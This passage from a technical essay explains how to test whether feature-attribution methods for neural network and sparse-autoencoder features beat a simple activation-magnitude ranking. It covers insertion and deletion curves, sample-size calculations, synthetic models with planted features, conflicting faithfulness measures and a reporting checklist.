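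In vision, *From Activation to Intervention* selects features by attribution for a similar purpose. It sums the absolute value of activation times sensitivity over an image's patches, so that positive and negative values at different positions don't cancel. The feature mentioned earlier, which ranked second by attribution but 146th by sensitivity, comes from this step. The method uses activation only to select features. When it combines their directions to edit an image, it weights them by sensitivity. The paper compares these edits with ones that follow the full gradient, but it doesn't test features selected by activation alone.

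### Results by type of output and selection of features

The experiments differ in what they measure and in which features they include, and both affect how useful activation appears.

| Output | Features compared | How activation does |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between image and class name (CLIP, last block) | Features active on the image | 45–73% of attribution's improvement over a random order in deletion |
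| Exact answer to a question (Gemma 2 9B) | Top features by average activation or by positive attribution | Much less damage than attribution, especially at later layers |
| Preference for "wonderful" over "awful" (GPT-2) | Top SHAP features for the sentence and on average | Being active accounts for SHAP's per-sentence advantage in importance |
| Probability of the correct answer (four language models) | Sets of up to ten features per task | Differences in activation match attribution in one model and trail it in three |

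Activation is most reliable when F measures the size of the state, where the two rankings can be identical. No experiment in the table uses such an output. The CLIP similarity comes closest, because only normalisation and a projection separate the features from the final vector, and activation does moderately well there. Activation does badly when the output depends on a detail that most of the input doesn't share, such as the answer to one of several questions about the same passage. It also does badly at the later layers of Gemma, so being close to the output isn't enough by itself.

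Which features are tested can make activation look better or worse. Testing only active features avoids the inactive-feature trap but leaves the harder problem of ordering features that could all affect the output. Average activation and average sensitivity are more informative when the selected features are common, while the covariance matters more for rare ones. The number of features removed at once also matters, as in the earlier GPT-2 experiment on a direction that many features share.

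In all of these settings, activation can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. It is still useful for screening, because a tester can discard inactive features without computing a gradient. This may leave a hundred candidates out of 100,000 for attribution to rank.

Of these experiments, only the one on CLIP compares activation order with attribution order on both insertion and deletion curves, and it covers only the first ten deletions. None searches for the best possible order, so the CLIP gap of 2.4 to 4.7 points is a lower limit on how much the best order could improve on activation order. The language model experiments measure accuracy or average effects at a few set sizes, which can't be converted into a difference in AUC.

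These experiments also don't report the angles between the directions of active features, so they don't test whether near-orthogonal directions make activation a better proxy. Guo and colleagues estimate how well the state's position along each selected feature's direction can be predicted from its positions along the other active features' directions. Those positions typically predict about 99% of the variation across prompts. This figure describes how the state varies, so it doesn't give the angles between the directions. Testing the idea would require measuring the cosines between the active features' directions, and between the gradient and the state, on the same inputs as the curves.

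## Designing a test that can separate attribution from activation

Insertion and deletion curves can support an attribution method only if a ranking that ignores the output, such as one by activation, does clearly worse on them. The tester can first compare the two rankings on the ordinary curves. If activation order does almost as well as attribution order, the next step is to use a different test or a model whose features have known effects.

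The attribution scores and the curves must also use the same F. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) ranked prompt tokens by their effect on a generated token's raw score, log-probability and probability. The three rankings correlated with each other at only 0.47 to 0.62. A method that explains the log-probability could therefore do worse than activation order on a curve of the raw score only because the two use different F.

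### Four orders on one plot

For each input, the tester plots both curves for four orders of the same active features: by attribution, by activation, at random, and by measured effect. A feature's measured effect is the fall in F when the tester removes only that feature. The random order is a baseline that uses no information about the features, while the activation order is a baseline that uses their activations but no information about F. The measured order shows roughly how well an informed ranking can do.

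If the replacement value r_i isn't zero, the activation order should sort by the size of f_i − r_i, the distance the edit moves the feature. A fifth order, which gives each activation the sign of its attribution score, is also worth adding. When many features lower F, a method can beat plain activation order just by getting the signs right, and the fifth order shows how much of the gain comes from that.

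The measured order is a strong comparison but not always the best one. Removing features one at a time misses those that can replace each other, so this order can score worse than a random one. It also requires one model run per feature. The features with the largest measured effects may also be specific to one SAE. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE from a separate training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The cause was a single direction that carried up to 99.9% of the variance in the state and that each SAE built from different features. A high score for the measured order may therefore be weak evidence about features that another SAE would also find.

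#### What a random order leaves open

A study of grocery sales shows why the plot should include the activation order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) tested attributions for a network that predicts 16 days of sales from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. For 30 randomly chosen products and stores, Kechyn masked the inputs in order of attribution and measured how fast the forecast changed, then did the same in random order. The average gap between the curves was 0.217 for deletion (p < 0.001) and 0.271 for insertion (p < 0.01). Results were similar across five random seeds.

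Kechyn concludes that the attributions reflect the model's real behavior. The result shows that the ranking contains information about which inputs move the forecast, but the experiment compared it only with a random order. A magnitude-only order would first mask the days whose values are furthest from the replacement value. Those edits change the input most, so they would probably move the forecast faster than random edits. If the replacement value is zero, masking a day without sales or promotions changes nothing, so the random order wastes steps on such days, which would be the inactive-feature trap again. The attribution method might still beat a magnitude-only order, but the experiment didn't test that.

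It is also unclear which method the test supports. Kechyn proposes measuring the effect of revealing whole groups of inputs, such as the recent trend, and argues against adding up SHAP scores within a group. But the test ranks individual inputs, and its random seeds control the reference data for SHAP, so SHAP probably produced the ranking.

Nguyen's test also lacks a magnitude-only order. Integrated gradients beat random orders on 91% of generated tokens for deletion and 78% for insertion. Because the scores use a zero vector as the replacement value, the matching magnitude-only order would sort tokens by the length of their embedding vectors.

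### Comparing headroom with noise

The next step is to measure how closely the activation and attribution orders agree, and how much the activation order could be improved. Rank correlation is the usual measure of agreement, but it can't replace comparing the areas under the curves. In the original five-feature example, the effects are 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Swapping either the first two features or the last two gives a rank correlation of 0.9 with the correct order, but swapping the first two lowers the insertion AUC ten times as much.

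High agreement between attribution methods isn't evidence that they're accurate. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times activation correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 on the probe with a hidden layer, but at no more than 0.28 with measured effects on the language model. All three scores grow with the distance between a feature's activation and its replacement value, which may explain much of the agreement. Scores from the probe's weights, which don't use activations, correlated with the other three at no more than 0.04.

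Headroom, the best known AUC minus the AUC of the activation order, then has to be large enough to detect. The tester computes the difference between two orders' AUCs on each input and takes the standard deviation σ of these paired differences. To detect an average difference of δ, the number of inputs needed is about

n = (2.8 × σ / δ)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. Power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. The headroom in the five-feature example is 0.004. If paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.03,

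n = (2.8 × 0.03 / 0.004)² = 21² = 441

The tester needs about 441 inputs if the method captures all the headroom. If it captures half, the difference is 0.002 and the tester needs 1,764. With a headroom of 0.013, as in the earlier case where activations varied three times as much as sensitivities on a log scale, the tester needs only about 42.

Testing both orders on the same inputs greatly reduces the number of inputs needed. If AUCs vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 0.15, because some predictions depend on a few features and others on many, testing the orders on separate sets would take about 22,000 inputs for each. With only 30 inputs, as in Kechyn's study, a paired test has 80% power to detect a mean difference of about half the standard deviation of the paired differences.

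The calculation treats inputs as independent, so 441 sentences from ten templates may provide only as much information as a much smaller independent sample. Computation can also limit the test. With 100 active features and one feature per step, three fixed orders need about 600 runs per input for both curves. Ten shuffled orders add 1,000 runs, and single removals add 100. The total for 441 inputs is about 750,000 runs.

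With enough inputs, any nonzero difference becomes statistically significant, even one too small to matter. The tester should therefore decide in advance on the smallest difference that would matter. If the headroom is smaller than that, collecting more data won't help, because even the best known ranking doesn't improve on activation by a useful amount on this test.

### Tests that take activation out of the comparison

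#### Matching features on activation

If two features have the same activation, activation gives no reason to rank one above the other. The tester can sort the active features into groups with similar activations and compare attribution order with random order inside each group, leaving features in other groups unchanged. If attribution order beats random order within a group, that is evidence that attribution carries information beyond activation.

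The five features had activations of 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1.6. If activations within a group can differ by up to a factor of two, the first two features form one group and the last three form another. In the second group, the effects are 1, 0.6 and 0.4, and the attribution order has an insertion AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.567 for the activation order and 0.5 for a random order. The activation order still does better than chance because activations in this group vary by a factor of two. Narrower groups would reduce this advantage but contain fewer features.

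The gap between attribution and activation is now 0.033 instead of 0.004 because the same difference in F is divided by a smaller total. The variation between inputs grows along with the gap, so the test doesn't need fewer inputs. The random order is now a fair baseline, but the test ignores comparisons between groups. The method's score therefore doesn't reflect that it put the first two features ahead of the other three, although those two account for 80% of F.

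#### Testing only the disagreements

Another option is to test only pairs of features that the two orders rank differently, since other pairs can't distinguish the orders. The tester removes each feature of the pair on its own and checks which removal lowers F more. Unless the two removals lower F equally, only one order ranked the pair correctly.

However, the orders can disagree because attribution has either picked up a real difference in sensitivity or made an error, and selecting disagreements collects both kinds. Suppose all effects are positive, the spread of log activation is 1.5 and the spread of log sensitivity is 0.5, as in the case with a headroom of 0.013. Suppose also that the attribution method estimates each log sensitivity with a random error. Ranking by activation orders 90% of all pairs correctly. With normal distributions, attribution gives the following results.

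| Spread of the method's error | Pairs on which the orders disagree | Attribution right on all pairs | Attribution right on disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 11% | 95% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 90% | 52% |

In the last row, the method orders 90% of all pairs correctly but only 52% of the selected pairs, which is little better than chance. The 52% fairly measures what the method adds to activation, but a reader could easily mistake it for overall accuracy. The tester should report the success rate alongside the share of pairs on which the method and activation disagree, and should use all of these pairs or a random sample. Picking the largest disagreements would select even more strongly for errors.

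For methods that use random sampling, such as SHAP or RISE, the tester can use the scores from one run to choose the pairs and then test the scores from another run. This removes the part of the selection effect that comes from sampling noise. It doesn't help with gradient times activation, whose errors are the same in every run.

#### Contrasting two outputs

Activations don't depend on F, so an activation order stays the same when F changes and the input is fixed, which puts it at a disadvantage. Let F be the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome", and suppose we run the insertion test on both F and −F. For any fixed order, the second curve is the first one upside down, so the signed area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends changes sign. The activation order's average area over the two tests is therefore exactly zero. This holds for any F, additive or not.

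An attribution method gives a different order for −F, so its two areas don't have to cancel. In the earlier example with effects of 9, 3, 2 and −4, the correct orders for F and −F each score 0.5 above the straight line. A tester can apply the same idea to two questions about one passage. The test checks whether the features ranked highest for one question matter more to its answer than to the other answer, and it gives a score of zero if the two ranked lists are identical.

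A contrast between two outputs hides any feature that raises both equally, such as one for place names. A method could be badly wrong about those features and still score just as well. The result also depends on which alternative output is used, because the features that favor "Paris" over "Rome" may differ from those that favor it over "London". A ranking that combines activations with the correct signs can still do well, so the signed activation order should stay on the plot.

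#### Scoring the sign of effects

Activation alone can't pass a test of whether removing a feature raises or lowers F, but a constant guess can score well. If 80% of removals lower F, always guessing "lower" is right 80% of the time. The 91% to 97% accuracy that Guo and colleagues found for gradients should therefore be reported alongside the accuracy of a constant guess. Alternatively, the tester can compute accuracy separately for removals that raise F and removals that lower it, then average the two. Any constant guess then scores 50%.

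This test ignores the size of effects, so a feature that changes F by 0.001 counts as much as one that changes it by 5. Setting a minimum effect size in advance excludes numerical noise. A method that predicts signs well can still rank features poorly by importance. In the SHAP experiment, the linear probe's weights predicted the direction of effects better than average SHAP scores did, but predicted their size worse, with a correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.26 for SHAP.

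#### Correlating predicted and measured effects

The tester can also skip the curves and compare each feature's score with the measured effect of removing it. Both may be large just because the activation is large. A *partial correlation* removes the part of the relation that activation explains. If r_ae is the correlation between attribution and effect, r_af between attribution and activation, and r_ef between effect and activation, it equals

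(r_ae − r_af r_ef) / √((1 − r_af²)(1 − r_ef²))

Suppose these correlations are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85. The partial correlation is then 0.035/0.230, or about 0.15, so most of the seemingly excellent correlation of 0.80 comes from activation.

Partial correlation removes only a straight-line relation with activation, so it works better on ranks or logarithms than on raw values with a few extreme features. When the activation and attribution scores are almost perfectly correlated, the result depends on tiny differences and becomes unstable. Partial correlation also gives a method no credit for correctly identifying effects that are proportional to activation. If all sensitivities are equal, controlling for activation leaves no variation in the effects for even a perfect method to explain.

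Dividing both the scores and the effects by activation can create a correlation where none existed, because both ratios become large when the activation is small. Guo and colleagues instead compared sets of features and divided only the measured effect by the length of the edit to h. Sets chosen by attribution still had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or regression slopes, so larger edits don't explain that advantage. The comparison did not include sets chosen by activation.

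### Planted features

On a trained model, a failed test can mean either that the attribution method is wrong or that the test can't detect what the method got right. A synthetic model with known effects helps separate these two cases. The following sketch sets activations and sensitivities independently.

1. Draw 200 random directions of length one in a space of 512 dimensions. A typical cosine between two of them is 0.044, so they are near-orthogonal.
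2. Draw a positive activation f_i for each feature, with a chosen spread on the log scale, and let h be the sum of the f_i d_i.
3. Draw a sensitivity s_i for each feature separately, with its own spread and any chosen share of negative signs.
4. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the directions, and compute g = D(DᵀD)⁻¹s. This vector satisfies d_i · g = s_i for every feature, despite the small overlaps.
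5. Let F = g · h. Removing feature i now lowers F by exactly f_i s_i, in any context.
6. Run the four orders, then repeat with new draws.

Step 4 works because there are fewer features than dimensions. With 1,000 features in the same space, the directions would no longer be independent, and the tester couldn't choose every sensitivity freely. The tester could still set the sensitivities of the features active on one input, but F would then differ between inputs.

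The results to expect follow from the earlier formulas.

| Setting | Expected result |
|---|---|
| All sensitivities equal | Headroom is zero, so any advantage over activation is an error in the test |
| Log spreads of 1.5 for activation and 0.5 for sensitivity | Insertion AUC near 0.87 for attribution and 0.86 for activation |
| Log spreads of 0.5 for activation and 1.5 for sensitivity | Insertion AUC near 0.87 for attribution and 0.64 for activation |
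| Random signs, half of them negative | Activation order is no better than random on average |

If a test can't separate the two orders in the third setting, it won't separate them on a trained model with less headroom. The tester can then add complications one at a time. Adding a product of two features to F shows how interactions change the measured order, and adding inactive features shows whether the code ranks them by mistake. Adding clusters of similar directions would make the geometry more realistic. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that trained dictionaries aren't perfectly orthogonal partly because they contain similar concepts, such as different numbers.

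A synthetic model can be used to check the test, but it gives little evidence of how an attribution method will perform on a real network. Planting a feature in a trained model is a compromise. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers, in which researchers add to the training data a word that gives away the answer, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top.

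To separate attribution from activation, the tester could also plant a decoy word that appears equally often but is unrelated to the answer. Both words should then produce active features, but only the word related to the answer should affect F. The tester has to confirm this by removing each word, because the model may have learned to use the decoy. The word edits in the SHAP study are less controlled because they fix the expected change in sentiment but not the features that produce it.

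### When measures of faithfulness disagree

These tests can favor different methods even when none contains a mistake. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains this by breaking each measure into the edited inputs it uses, the model response it counts as good, and the way it combines the results. The paper sorts eight measures into three groups. The first checks whether the scores match the changes in F. The second checks whether disturbing the top features changes F. The third, which includes insertion AUC, checks whether the top features are enough to keep F high, or whether F stays the same when the other features change.

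Their example has four features and an output of 20 on the intact input. Removing one feature lowers F by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. *Infidelity* is the average squared difference between the scores and these changes, so lower is better. Their other two measures keep or remove the two highest-ranked features. The AUCs in the last two columns follow from the same outputs.

| Order of features | Infidelity | F with only the top two | Fall in F without the top two | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
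|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 | 0.450 | 0.400 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 28 | 6 | 19 | 0.413 | 0.363 |

The first row ranks the features by their measured individual effects. This order has a perfect infidelity score and the best deletion AUC, but it does worst of the three when the tester keeps or removes the top two features together. The second order is best for preserving the output with two features, and the third is best for destroying it by removing two.

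Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. A list of important features can mean that the output depends on those features, that they are enough to produce it, or that their scores predict how much it will change. The word "faithfulness" alone doesn't specify which of these claims to test. Nguyen's results fit this view. For integrated gradients, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in F had a correlation of only −0.26 with the ranking's performance on deletion and −0.22 with its performance on insertion.

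The purpose of the explanation can determine some of these choices, including the replacement value. When American lenders refuse credit, they must send the applicant a notice stating the main reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, using the profile of an approved applicant as the source of replacement values. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this profile should be close to the threshold for approval, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short.

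It doesn't settle how to treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the short history or the high credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would leave two faults out of the notice if either is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one changes nothing.

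For features inside a model, the choice could look like this.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Comparison with activation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress a behavior by removing a few features | Fall in F after removing sets of the intended size | Remove equally many of the most active features |
| Find a small set that preserves a behavior | Insertion curve up to that size | Restore the most active features first |
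| Predict how much a removal will change F | Infidelity, or correlation with measured effects | Activation times one fitted constant, or a partial correlation |
| Learn whether a feature raises or lowers F | Accuracy of signs, averaged over both directions | A constant guess |

The fitted constant in the third row matters because activations are not in the units of F. Without it, almost any attribution method would beat activation on infidelity just because its scores were roughly the right size.

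### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which covers the model, the output, the features, the replacement value, random seeds and known weaknesses. It includes at least one measure of faithfulness and at least one of stability, but no comparison with activation. Their sample report on integrated gradients gives an insertion AUC of 0.74, but no AUC for any other feature ordering. The following items would fill this gap for insertion and deletion tests.

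1. The purpose of the explanation, and the claim that the test checks.
2. The exact F, and whether the attribution scores and the curves both use it.
3. The features in the ranking, how many were active on each input, and what the horizontal axis covers.
4. The replacement value, the step size, and the treatment of the SAE's reconstruction error.
5. Results for attribution, activation, random and measured-effect orders on the same inputs, with a signed activation order if some effects are negative.
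6. The headroom, how the tester searched for the best order, and the smallest difference worth detecting.
7. The number of independent inputs, and the average and standard deviation of the paired differences between attribution and activation.
8. For any test that matches or selects features, the rule for choosing them and the share of features or pairs left out.
9. Results on a synthetic model with no headroom and on one with plenty.
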